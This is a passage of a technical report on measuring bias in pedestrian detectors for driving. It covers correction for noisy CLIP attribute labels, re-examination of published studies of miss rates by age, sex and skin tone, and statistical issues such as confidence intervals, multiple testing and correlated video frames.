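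A tester could get better evidence by having people label every pedestrian the detector missed and a random sample of those it found. At 4 seconds per judgement, labelling 600 missed and 600 detected pedestrians takes 80 minutes per attribute. The tester could then compare CLIP's error rates in the two groups, separately for pedestrians in bright and in dark clothes, to see whether its labels are less reliable for those the detector misses.

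## Correcting for wrong labels: weaknesses of three driving models

Gannamaneni and colleagues checked samples of CLIP's labels to correct for their errors. Their method, the Systematic Weakness Detector, searches for slices with a high miss rate and adjusts each rate for the precision of the labels. The adjustment is reliable only if the labels carry enough information and their errors are unrelated to the detector's misses. At least one of these conditions is doubtful for several of the weaknesses the method found in driving models.

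### How wrong labels shrink a gap

CLIP labels some people with light skin as having dark skin, and vice versa, so the miss rate for each labelled group is a mixture of the miss rates for the two real groups.

Let $m_1$ be the true miss rate of people who have an attribute and $m_0$ that of people who don't. The tester can't see these, only the observed miss rates $o_1$ and $o_0$ of the people labelled as having it or not. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of each labelled group whose label is correct, then

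$$o_1 = q_1 m_1 + (1-q_1)\,m_0, \qquad o_0 = (1-q_0)\,m_1 + q_0 m_0$$

This assumes that the detector misses mislabelled people as often as correctly labelled people from the same real group. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$o_1 - o_0 = k\,(m_1 - m_0), \qquad k = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

The label factor $k$ is the observed gap divided by the true gap. It is 1 when the labels are perfect and 0.5 when wrong labels halve the gap. The same effect occurs in medical studies that put some patients in the wrong group. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, such errors reduce the apparent effect in most cases, which is a particular concern when a study finds almost no effect.

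### Recovering the true miss rates

With two equations and two unknowns, the tester can solve for the true miss rates. Multiplying the first equation by $q_0$ and the second by $1-q_1$, then subtracting, removes $m_0$ and leaves $k\,m_1$ on the right. Dividing by $k$ gives the corrected miss rate, and the other follows in the same way:

$$m_1 = \frac{q_0\,o_1 - (1-q_1)\,o_0}{k}, \qquad m_0 = \frac{q_1\,o_0 - (1-q_0)\,o_1}{k}$$

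For example, the label check on Cityscapes found that 55% of "dark skin" labels and 95% of "white skin" labels were correct, so $k$ is 0.5. If the observed miss rates were 20% for "dark" and 10% for "white", the corrected ones would be

$$m_1 = \frac{0.95 \times 0.20 - 0.45 \times 0.10}{0.5} = 0.29, \qquad m_0 = \frac{0.55 \times 0.10 - 0.05 \times 0.20}{0.5} = 0.09$$

The gap grows from 10 to 20 percentage points. Epidemiologists have long used similar corrections. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* traces one of them, the matrix method, to a 1977 paper by Barron.

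Checking every pair of attributes by eye would take too much work, so Gannamaneni and colleagues calculate a pair's precision by multiplying the precisions of its two attributes. On RailSem19, 42% of "young" labels and 56% of "dark skin" labels were correct, so the method assumes that both labels are correct for $0.42 \times 0.56$, or about 24%, of the people who received both. The label factors multiply too, so pairs usually preserve much less of the true gap than single attributes do.

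### When label errors and misses go together

The correction can increase the error if the detector is more likely to miss mislabelled people. In the earlier example of clothing and shade, the true miss rates were 5% for people in dark clothes and 8.7% for people in bright ones. The observed rates were 6.7% and 4.2%, so the detector wrongly appeared to miss people in dark clothes more often. The formula changes the observed rates to 8.6% and 3.2%, which widens this false gap.

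The full equation has two extra terms. Let $\hat m_1$ be the corrected miss rate from the simple formula and $r$ the recall of the label. In each real group, $\delta$ is the miss rate of mislabelled people minus that of correctly labelled people, with $\delta_1$ for people who have the attribute and $\delta_0$ for those who don't:

$$m_1 = \hat m_1 + \delta_1\left(\frac{q_1 q_0}{k} - r\right) - \delta_0\,\frac{(1-q_1)\,q_0}{k}$$

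In the clothing example, $\delta_1$ is zero because the detector misses 5% of people in dark clothes whatever their label. Among people in bright clothes, it misses 10% of those who are mislabelled and 4% of the others, so $\delta_0$ is 6 percentage points. The last term subtracts 3.6 points from 8.6%, which gives the true 5%.

Researchers who study discrimination in lending face the same problem, because they often have to guess an applicant's race from the neighbourhood. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that such guesses can exaggerate the gap between groups if the lender's decisions also vary with the neighbourhood.

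Gannamaneni and colleagues leave out the extra terms because $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ take a lot of work to estimate, especially for pairs of attributes. One alternative is to report a range instead of a single corrected value. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021) derives limits on the error of a measured gap without strong assumptions about independence. In its simulations, even loose information about the correlations tightened these limits.

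### Labels that carry almost no information

The formula fails when $k$ is close to zero. If 30% of the people labelled "pale" are pale and 70% of those labelled "not pale" are not, both groups contain 30% pale people. Their observed miss rates should be equal whatever the true rates are, and the formula divides zero by zero. When $k$ is 0.05, the formula turns an observed gap of 1 percentage point into a corrected gap of 20 points, though chance alone could easily produce the observed gap.

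The Systematic Weakness Detector therefore discards slices for which $k$ is close to zero, but the paper gives no numerical limit. A negative $k$ means that the labels are worse than guessing, because people labelled as having the attribute are less likely to have it than people labelled as lacking it. The formula still works in that case if the tester knows the precision accurately.

### The simulation

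Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial table of 200,000 samples with nine binary attributes. They chose the true attributes and the errors themselves, so they knew which slices were weak. They then generated wrong labels at three levels of quality, with 100 runs for each.

| Label quality | Correct for value 1 | Correct for value 0 | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80–100% | 80–100% | 0.6 to 1.0 |
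| Medium | 40–60% | 40–70% | −0.2 to 0.3 |
| Bad | 10–40% | 30–60% | −0.6 to 0.0 |

About 30 of the 162 possible slices were truly weak. With good labels, the search found nearly all of them with or without the correction. With medium and bad labels, the gaps between observed miss rates shrank considerably, and the uncorrected search missed many weak slices. The corrected search found most of them but also reported more slices that weren't weak. The corrected miss rates were close to the true values or too high, which the researchers consider safer than too low.

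The level names are misleading, because the "bad" labels were never better than guessing and the "medium" labels were often no better than guessing either. Real labels can also fall between the levels tested, as the RailSem19 labels for age and skin colour fall between "good" and "medium". (The paper calls the percentages precision, but they seem to be the chance of labelling each value correctly. The two labels fall in the gap on either reading.) The simulation also made label errors independent of detector errors, so it doesn't test the assumption of independence, which is the one most likely to fail on real images.

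### A check against true labels

The CelebA portraits come with human labels, so corrected error rates could be compared with true ones. The image classifier under test failed to recognise a person in 5.6% of the portraits. All its worst slices involved hats, probably because it classified the picture by the hat and labelled it "artifact". The table shows the seven slices that the Systematic Weakness Detector ranked weakest.

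| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no glasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Hat, no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The observed error is too low in every row, by 16 percentage points on average. The corrected error is off by 10 points on average and is too high in six of the seven rows. For people who weren't smiling, the correction made the estimate worse, from 9 points too low to 15 points too high. The slices overlap heavily, since most people in hats have no goatee and aren't bald, so the seven results are not independent.

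The correction made less difference to the ranking. The corrected search's seven slices include all six that are weakest by the true labels, while the uncorrected top seven include five of them. The uncorrected search ranked "hat, pale skin" first, although CLIP barely distinguishes pale skin from other skin. The corrected search discarded that slice because its label factor was too low.

### Results for the driving models

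For the driving models, Gannamaneni and colleagues had no true labels and relied on the 60 checked crops per attribute. They searched every attribute and every pair of attributes, ranking slices mainly by miss rate and partly by size. They ran the search once with observed miss rates and once with corrected ones, then merged the two lists.

The three networks and their test data differ considerably:

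- Faster R-CNN, a detector, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K. About 2,240 pedestrians remained after the removal of small ones, and the overall miss rate was 5.7%.
- SETR, a segmentation network, on 3,475 Cityscapes images, with about 7,470 pedestrians and an overall miss rate of 1.5%.
- Panoptic-FCN, which outlines each person separately, on 8,500 RailSem19 images, with about 2,120 people and an overall miss rate of 64%. An industrial partner had trained it on its own data and RailSem19.

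The overall miss rates and totals can be calculated from the published slice results. The next table lists the five weakest slices for each network. Its last column gives the label factor, which is calculated from the published precisions and assumes that BDD100K's own occlusion labels are perfect.

| Network | Slice | People | Corrected miss rate | Label factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | not blurry, occluded | 319 | 22.1% | 0.19 |
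| Faster R-CNN | not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% | 0.11 |
| Faster R-CNN | not blurry, adult | 466 | 14.7% | 0.12 |
| Faster R-CNN | not blurry | 773 | 12.6% | 0.19 |
| Faster R-CNN | not blurry, male | 582 | 12.6% | 0.15 |
| SETR | adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% | 0.28 |
| SETR | dark skin, dark clothing | 591 | 9.2% | 0.25 |
| SETR | female, dark skin | 349 | 9.0% | 0.47 |
| SETR | dark skin, not blurry | 766 | 7.8% | 0.29 |
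| SETR | dark skin | 997 | 5.9% | 0.50 |
| Panoptic-FCN | young | 541 | 86.6% | 0.39 |
| Panoptic-FCN | young, not a construction worker | 510 | 87.2% | 0.24 |
| Panoptic-FCN | dark skin, dark clothing | 405 | 88.2% | 0.27 |
| Panoptic-FCN | young, not blurry | 349 | 91.0% | 0.28 |
| Panoptic-FCN | young, dark skin | 173 | 100% | 0.18 |

The slice sizes also seem to be corrected estimates. On RailSem19, the published precision and recall imply that CLIP labelled more than half of the people as young, but the "young" slice contains only about a quarter of them. If the sizes are estimates, so is the figure of 173 people in the last row, and those people can't be individually identified.

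The miss rates can't be compared between networks. SETR and Panoptic-FCN were tested partly on images from their training data, which probably makes their miss rates lower than they would be on new scenes. The paper also doesn't give the IoU threshold for counting a pedestrian as detected, so it's unclear whether Panoptic-FCN failed to detect most people or only outlined them badly.

### A miss rate above 100%

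The last RailSem19 row doesn't fit the others. Gannamaneni and colleagues also publish each slice's performance degradation, which is the overall miss rate minus that of the slice. Adding the two figures should therefore give the same overall miss rate in every row. For the first four slices it does:

$$0.8663 - 0.2220 = 0.6443$$

For young people with dark skin, it gives a different value:

$$1.0000 - 0.4602 = 0.5398$$

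If the overall miss rate is 0.6443, a difference of 0.4602 corresponds to a slice miss rate of 1.1045, or about 110%. Most likely, the correction produced this impossible value and the software capped it at 100% only after calculating the difference, though the paper doesn't mention a cap.

A value above 100% can easily arise with a label factor of 0.18. Written out for this pair, the correction is

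$$m = 4.92\,o_{\text{young, dark}} - 2.43\,o_{\text{young, white}} - 2.94\,o_{\text{adult, dark}} + 1.45\,o_{\text{adult, white}}$$

If the observed miss rate were 74% for people labelled "young" and "dark" and 64% for the other three groups, the corrected rate would be about 110%. In a group of a few hundred people, chance can easily make the observed rate 3 points too high, which would raise the corrected rate by 15 points. The 100% figure therefore doesn't show that the network missed every young person with dark skin. The group may still be a real weakness, but its true miss rate is unknown.

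### Blur in BDD100K

All five BDD100K slices contain the attribute "not blurry". This is weak evidence for the surprising conclusion that the detector misses sharp figures more often than blurred ones. Only 48% of the "not blurry" labels and 71% of the "blurry" labels were correct. The published results imply observed miss rates of about 7.1% for "not blurry" and 5.1% for "blurry", a gap of only 2 points.

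Each precision has a standard deviation of about 6 points because it comes from 60 crops. If both were 6 points higher, the corrected miss rate for "not blurry" would be 10% instead of 12.6%. If both were 6 points lower, it would be 24%. This range doesn't include chance differences in the observed miss rates. Occlusion and dark clothing may well be real weaknesses of this detector, but they appear in the results only together with the blur label.

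### Skin colour in Cityscapes

The Cityscapes results are less sensitive to errors in the estimated precision of the labels. The observed miss rates were about 3.6% for "dark skin" and 1.1% for "white skin". The corrected miss rate for people with dark skin is 5.9%, and changing the estimated precision by the same 6 points (3 for the more reliable "white" label) only moves it to between 5.3% and 6.8%. If the corrected figure is right, people with dark skin make up 13% of the pedestrians and more than half of the misses.

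They are more sensitive to a link between label errors and misses, which poor light could cause. If the network missed 6.2% of the light-skinned people whom CLIP labelled as dark, but only 1.0% of other light-skinned people, the observed miss rates would be the same. The true miss rate for people with dark skin would then be 1.5%, the overall average. Gannamaneni and colleagues link the recurring attributes to the many night scenes in BDD100K and grey scenes in Cityscapes, so light could also be a confounder even if every label were correct.

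Checking the labels of the missed pedestrians by hand would be quick, because SETR missed only about 110.

### Which pedestrians the results cover

The search left out small pedestrians, but the paper doesn't give the minimum size, so we don't know how far away a pedestrian can be before the results stop applying. That distance may be shorter than the braking distance at higher speeds.

Removing small figures also doesn't fully separate size from age. The remaining young people may still be smaller than the adults, which could explain part of the result on RailSem19. The search included ten size classes, but none appears among the five weakest slices for any network. It included occlusion only for BDD100K, so on the other two datasets a slice could look weak because more of its people were partly hidden.

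### Alternatives to a single corrected value

A tester can include the uncertainty of the labels in the result. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* does this for diet reports that may be wrong. It assigns a probability distribution to the precision of the reports instead of a fixed value, and includes a scenario in which reporting errors depend on the health outcome. Applied to "not blurry", this approach would give a wide range of possible miss rates instead of 12.6%.

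In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each object a score from 0 to 1 instead of dividing people into two groups. The score is the probability a vision-language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether a description fits the object. They accept the description as a weakness if the detector's error rate rises with the score. They argue that a Bayesian correction needs a fixed list of attributes, whereas their method can also test open descriptions of context or position. On their own benchmark, 73% of the ten top-ranked detection results were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method.

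This test gives no corrected miss rate, and it doesn't rule out shared causes. If shade raises both the score for "dark skin" and the number of misses, the error rate will rise with the score even if skin colour has no effect. The test also uses the steepest slope among many small groups of objects, some with as few as five members, so chance can produce a rising trend.

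## Age, sex and skin tone: when a gap is statistically significant

Even with perfect labels, chance can make a detector look worse on one group of pedestrians than on another. Suppose it misses 5 of 25 children. The observed miss rate is 20%, but 25 other children might have given quite a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows which true miss rates are reasonably compatible with the result. One common formula, the score interval, uses the observed rate $\hat p$, the number of pedestrians $n$ and $z = 1.96$:

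$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a detector misses 5 of 25 children, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 39%. If it misses 100 of 500, the interval runs from about 17% to 24%. Children and people with dark skin are rare in most driving datasets, so claims about them often rest on small samples.

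### Eight detectors tested on 20,115 pedestrians

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) compared the miss rates of eight pretrained detectors by age, sex and skin tone. Four detect many kinds of object (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and four are specialised for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet).

The team used 8,311 images: 1,525 from CityPersons, 4,553 from EuroCity Persons (2,126 taken at night) and 2,233 from BDD100K. Two annotators labelled the age and sex of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly occluded, and a third person helped settle disagreements. They labelled 19,524 people as adults and 591 as children, and 8,805 as male and 7,265 as female. Part of BDD100K already had skin-tone labels, for 2,724 people with light skin and 789 with dark skin.

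To decide whether a gap was significant, Li and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the miss rates of two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, and $m$ is the miss rate of both groups together, then

$$z = \frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{m(1-m)\left(\dfrac{1}{n_1}+\dfrac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the true miss rates are equal. It falls below 0.05, the team's threshold, when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For example, RetinaNet missed 227 of the light-skinned people (8.33%) and 35 of the dark-skinned people (4.44%), which gives a $z$ of 3.67 and a p-value of about 0.0002.

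The table shows the miss rates on all the datasets together.

| Detector | Male | Female | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 9.8% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 10.7% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
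| ALFNet | 30.9% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 33.5% | 35.3% | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 29.8% | 31.0% | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 40.3% | 41.6% | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 21.5% | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

The gap between children and adults is by far the largest, averaging 20 percentage points. Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults on every dataset, and 30 of these 32 gaps were significant. Even CSP's overall gap, the smallest of the eight, has a $z$ of about 6, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Significance doesn't establish the cause, though, and much of the gap may come from children appearing shorter in the image. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small boxes.

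An earlier study with different images and detectors supports the age result. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and sex labels to the INRIA Person Dataset and tested the 24 best methods from the Caltech benchmark. All 24 missed more children than adults, and the difference was significant. On average, they also missed women more often than men, but that difference was not significant.

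Li and colleagues likewise found no significant average gap by sex. The average gap by skin tone was only 0.4 points, but this average combines opposite results. All four general detectors missed people with light skin more often, by 2.5 points on average. Three of the four specialised detectors missed people with dark skin more often, and the fourth, PRNet, showed almost no difference. On average, the specialised detectors' miss rate was 1.6 points higher for dark skin.

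### Whether the gaps grow at night

By day, the detectors missed men and women almost equally often. At night, they missed 33.2% of the men and 36.6% of the women on average. All eight missed a larger share of the women, and six of the gaps were statistically significant.

This is reasonable evidence of a difference in the night images, but darkness may not be its cause. Most of the people in the night sample came from EuroCity Persons, while the daytime sample also included CityPersons and most of BDD100K. The comparison therefore mixes lighting with differences in cameras, cities and clothing. The eight detectors were also tested on the same pedestrians, so if the women happened to stand in darker places than the men, that could produce a gap in all eight.

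Li and colleagues also conclude that low brightness increases the bias against children, because the average age gap grew from 22.5 points by day to 25.5 at night. The evidence for this is much weaker, since the published percentages imply that the night sample had only 71 children. For a single detector with the average miss rates, the 3-point change would have a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 12 points. The gap was significant both by day and at night, but testing whether it changed requires comparing the two gaps with each other.

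Whether the gap between children and adults grows at night also depends on how the tester measures it. The gap in percentage points grew, but the ratio of children's average miss rate to that of adults fell from 2.2 by day to 1.7 at night.

The results for rain come from an even smaller sample. The average age gap was 21.3 points in dry weather and 21.6 in rain, but judging by the percentages, the rainy images showed just 20 children. One more missed child would raise a detector's miss rate for that group by 5 points.

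### How many pedestrians a test needs

A gap that isn't significant may still be real. A test's power is the probability that it will find a gap of a given size. For two equally large groups and a power of 80%, the number of pedestrians needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[m_1(1-m_1)+m_2(1-m_2)\big]}{(m_1-m_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the power of 80%. To tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 15%, a tester needs

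$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

pedestrians per group. To tell 5% from 6%, the number rises to about 8,100.

Li and colleagues' skin-tone sample was large enough to reveal moderate gaps in the better detectors. If a detector misses about 5% of people, a sample of 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians gives an 80% chance of finding a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. If it misses half, the gap has to be almost 6 points for the same chance. The night sample included only 119 dark-skinned pedestrians. YOLOX missed three of them, or 2.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 7%, so the night results can't rule out a considerable difference by skin tone.

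### How the claim about skin tone changed

Li and colleagues first released their study in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. They reported significant bias against both children and people with dark skin, and wrote that low brightness and low contrast made the skin-tone bias worse. A later revision was titled *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, and the journal version is *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

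The revision kept the age result but no longer found a general disadvantage for people with dark skin, and it put more emphasis on women at night. The effect of low contrast on the skin-tone gap now varied by detector. CSP and PRNet performed worse on dark skin, while RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN performed worse on light skin. The revised introduction still claims significant bias by skin tone in one place, although it also gives the gap as only 0.44 points.

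The results for dry weather show where the change came from.

| Detector | Light skin, first version | Dark skin, first version | Light skin, revised | Dark skin, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7% | 37.0% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
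| CSP | 52.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| MGAN | 44.5% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| PRNet | 51.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

In the first version, YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for almost 90% of the 7.4-point average gap. In the revised version, their miss rates for dark skin are only about a tenth as high, while the other six detectors' results have hardly changed. YOLOX's miss rate for men in dry weather also fell, from 27.5% to 9.6%, so the team may have used a different version or setting of the detector. But a better detector wouldn't obviously help people with dark skin so much more than people with light skin. The first evaluation may also have contained an error, though the published rates alone can't confirm it.

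A significance test would not have revealed such a problem. With groups of 2,724 and 789 people, a gap of 27 points is far too large to be due to chance, so the first version's result for YOLOX was highly significant. The test only accounts for chance in which pedestrians were sampled, and it assumes that the labels, the detector's output and the matching of boxes are correct.

The original claim is still repeated. King's College London announced it in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, which also warned about driving at night. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the reported failures as a credible risk of harm in its entry *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023). *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) also presents higher miss rates for darker skin as an empirical finding in its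 introduction, but its own tests concern pose and occlusion, so they don't replicate the claim.

### The earlier study of skin tone

The skin-tone labels came from Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), whose paper *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* reported that detectors performed worse on people with darker skin. They divided pedestrians in BDD100K by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns, and counted types 1 to 3 as light and types 4 to 6 as dark. They kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because even a single annotator labelled smaller figures inconsistently. For the training set, three paid online workers judged each person and two had to agree. The researchers labelled the validation set themselves.

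They measured average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds into one score. The table shows AP averaged over eight detectors trained on COCO, at two IoU thresholds.

| Test images | AP at IoU 0.5, light skin | AP at IoU 0.5, dark skin | AP at IoU 0.75, light skin | AP at IoU 0.75, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation part (387 light, 100 dark) | 92.0% | 91.4% | 67.1% | 55.9% |
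| Training part (2,724 light, 789 dark) | 90.7% | 93.2% | 62.0% | 62.2% |

The evidence for the claim is an 11-point gap on the validation split at an IoU of 0.75. At 0.5, the gap almost disappears. The detectors therefore found people with dark skin about as well as people with light skin, but drew less accurate boxes around them. Less accurate boxes make it harder to estimate where a person is, but the detector has still found the person. BDD100K's boxes also often include umbrellas and suitcases, which COCO's usually leave out, so differences in what people carried could affect the score at 0.75.

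Wilson and colleagues were open about how small the sample was. With 100 dark-skinned people, they calculated that a score could be off by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{100}} \approx 0.17$$

or 17 points, which is more than the gap they observed. To confirm a gap of 5 points, they estimated that they would need 12,000 people with light skin and 4,000 with dark skin. They argued that the pattern was still credible because it appeared in different detectors and throughout training. But all these detectors saw the same 487 people. Testing more detectors doesn't make a sample of pedestrians more representative.

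Wilson and colleagues also tested the COCO-trained detectors on the training part of BDD100K, which those detectors had never seen. It has seven times as many labelled people as the validation part, and the gap disappeared. They thought the validation result might be due to chance, or the two parts might differ greatly. They then removed occluded people, which left 1,855 with light skin and 570 with dark skin, and a gap of 3.5 points appeared at an IoU of 0.75. At 0.5, the score for dark skin was still slightly higher.

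Li and colleagues criticise the 2019 study for using only one dataset, but their skin-tone comparison uses the same one. Their label counts exactly match those in the training part of Wilson and colleagues' data. The revised result therefore retests detectors on the same people and is not an independent replication. It agrees with the earlier finding that this larger sample shows no general disadvantage for dark skin at an IoU of 0.5. The more recent Cityscapes result, in which dark skin was among the weakest slices, uses different images but depends on CLIP's unreliable labels.

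### Testing many slices at once

With a limit of 5%, a test declares a gap significant in one out of 20 cases where there is none. Of the 162 slices that nine two-valued attributes produce, singly and in pairs, about eight would therefore pass even if the detector had no real weakness:

$$162 \times 0.05 = 8.1$$

Because the slices overlap, false findings tend to occur together, but the overlap doesn't change their expected number. Li and colleagues made more than 100 comparisons between groups, detectors and conditions, and applied a significance threshold of 0.05 to each.

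The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 162 slices, a p-value has to be below 0.05/162, or about 0.0003. This keeps the probability of even one false finding at no more than 5%, but makes real weaknesses harder to find. With the correction, detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15% with 80% power takes about 1,700 pedestrians per group instead of 680.

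A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all reported ones. Suppose 30 of the 162 slices are truly weak and the tests find all of them. Without a correction, the other 132 would add six or seven false findings, or about 18% of the total. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can keep this share at 5%. The tester sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the highest position $k$ at which

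$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\times 0.05$$

All results up to that position count as findings. The usual guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive correlation, so results from heavily overlapping slices need more caution.

Li and colleagues' eight comparisons by skin tone show the difference. The p-values below are calculated from their miss rates and label counts. A positive gap means the detector had a higher miss rate for people with light skin.

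| Detector | Gap in points | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.9 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.6 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 2.2 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| CSP | −3.4 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| YOLOX | 1.4 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| MGAN | −1.9 | 0.34 | 0.038 |
| ALFNet | −1.4 | 0.47 | 0.044 |
| PRNet | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.050 |

Three skin-tone gaps are statistically significant without a correction for multiple tests, and in all three the detector does worse on people with light skin. All three remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The Bonferroni limit for eight tests is 0.006, and Cascade R-CNN's gap does not meet it. If the tester also counts the 16 comparisons by age and sex in the same table, the limit drops to 0.002, and of the three skin-tone gaps, only RetinaNet's remains significant.

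### Confirming a weakness on new data

Searching for the worst slice also exaggerates how bad it is. Suppose a detector misses 6% of pedestrians whatever their attributes, and a tester examines 162 separate slices of 100 people each. The worst slice will typically have about 13 misses, more than twice the average. If the tester collected another 100 people with the same attributes, the detector would miss about six.

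The best protection is to search for weaknesses in one part of the data and test them in another. The tester writes down the slice and the expected direction of the gap before looking at the second part. If the tester is confirming only one slice, the ordinary 5% limit is enough, and the search does not exaggerate the new miss rate. If the tester is confirming several, the correction only has to cover those few. But each part contains fewer pedestrians, which is a serious problem for groups as small as the 71 children at night.

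Wilson and colleagues explain in a footnote that they looked at occlusion because of unexpected results on the training set. Removing occluded people was sensible, but the gap they found afterwards is a hypothesis to test on another dataset. Other plausible choices, such as a different minimum size or only daytime images, could have given different results.

### Several frames of the same person

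The formulas for intervals and p-values assume that every pedestrian is an independent case. Successive video frames of one person are not, because the coat, height and background hardly change. If $\rho$ is the correlation between misses in different frames, then $k$ frames carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. For ten frames with a correlation of 0.5, this is

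$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.5} \approx 1.8$$

More frames hardly help. With this correlation, even a thousand frames of one person are worth less than two independent observations.

Suppose a test set has ten frames each of 100 people, and the detector misses 10% of the 1,000 figures. Treating the figures as independent gives a confidence interval of about plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation between frames of the same person, the test set is equivalent to only about 180 independent observations, and the interval widens to plus or minus 4.4 points. This problem affects benchmarks made from video, such as Caltech.

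One solution is to use a single frame per person. Another is the cluster bootstrap, in which software repeatedly draws a random sample of people, with all their frames, and recalculates the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the tester searches for gaps in one part of the data and confirms them in another, all frames of a person also have to stay in the same part. Otherwise the detector may miss the same person's coat in both parts, and the second miss would look like confirmation.

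Results for people in the same image are also correlated, though usually less strongly. Li and colleagues' 20,115 age labels come from 5,933 images, an average of 3.4 people per image. If the correlation within an image were 0.1, the labels would be equivalent to about 16,200 independent ones. That would not change the conclusion about the overall age gap, but it could move a borderline result, such as Cascade R-CNN's gap by skin tone, closer to the significance threshold.

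### Whether the gap matters for safety

A statistically significant gap can still be small. If a detector misses 5.0% of one group and 5.5% of another, with 50,000 people in each, the difference is highly significant ($z$ is about 3.5) but amounts to one additional miss per 200 people. On the other hand, a detector that misses 2 of 20 wheelchair users and 5% of everyone else shows no significant gap, but its true miss rate for wheelchair users could be as high as 30%. For a safety argument, that result is a reason to collect more data.

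It is therefore more useful to decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable and compare the whole confidence interval with that limit. Suppose the limit is 1 point. Faster R-CNN's miss rate for women is 0.3 points higher than for men, with an interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the data indicate that the gap is acceptable. Its miss rate for children is 21 points higher than for adults, with an interval from 17 to 24, so that gap is clearly too large. If an interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive. The choice of limit is a judgment about safety and can't be derived from statistics.

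A car's camera records each person in many frames, so single-frame miss rates don't show how often the car would fail to react. With video, a tester can count the people whom the detector misses throughout the braking distance, and compare groups on that figure.

The size of the gap is also a poor basis for choosing a detector. Across the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, the four with the lowest miss rates for adults have the four largest age gaps. CSP has the smallest gap, at 12.7 points, but misses half of the children. Faster R-CNN has a gap of 20.8 points but misses about a quarter of them, so it is safer for both children and adults, provided that it doesn't achieve this by raising many more false alarms. Li and colleagues still argue that accuracy and fairness can improve together, because the detectors had lower miss rates and smaller gaps by day than at night.

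## Night and reflective clothing: evidence from braking tests and crashes

Many new cars have pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when someone is in the car's path and the driver doesn't react. Tests of this function evaluate the whole vehicle, including its sensors, software and brakes, while benchmarks score only a detector on stored images. Evidence from test tracks, crash statistics and investigations of individual crashes shows that performance varies widely with lighting and clothing, but dark clothing is not always the worst case.

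### Reflective strips on a test track

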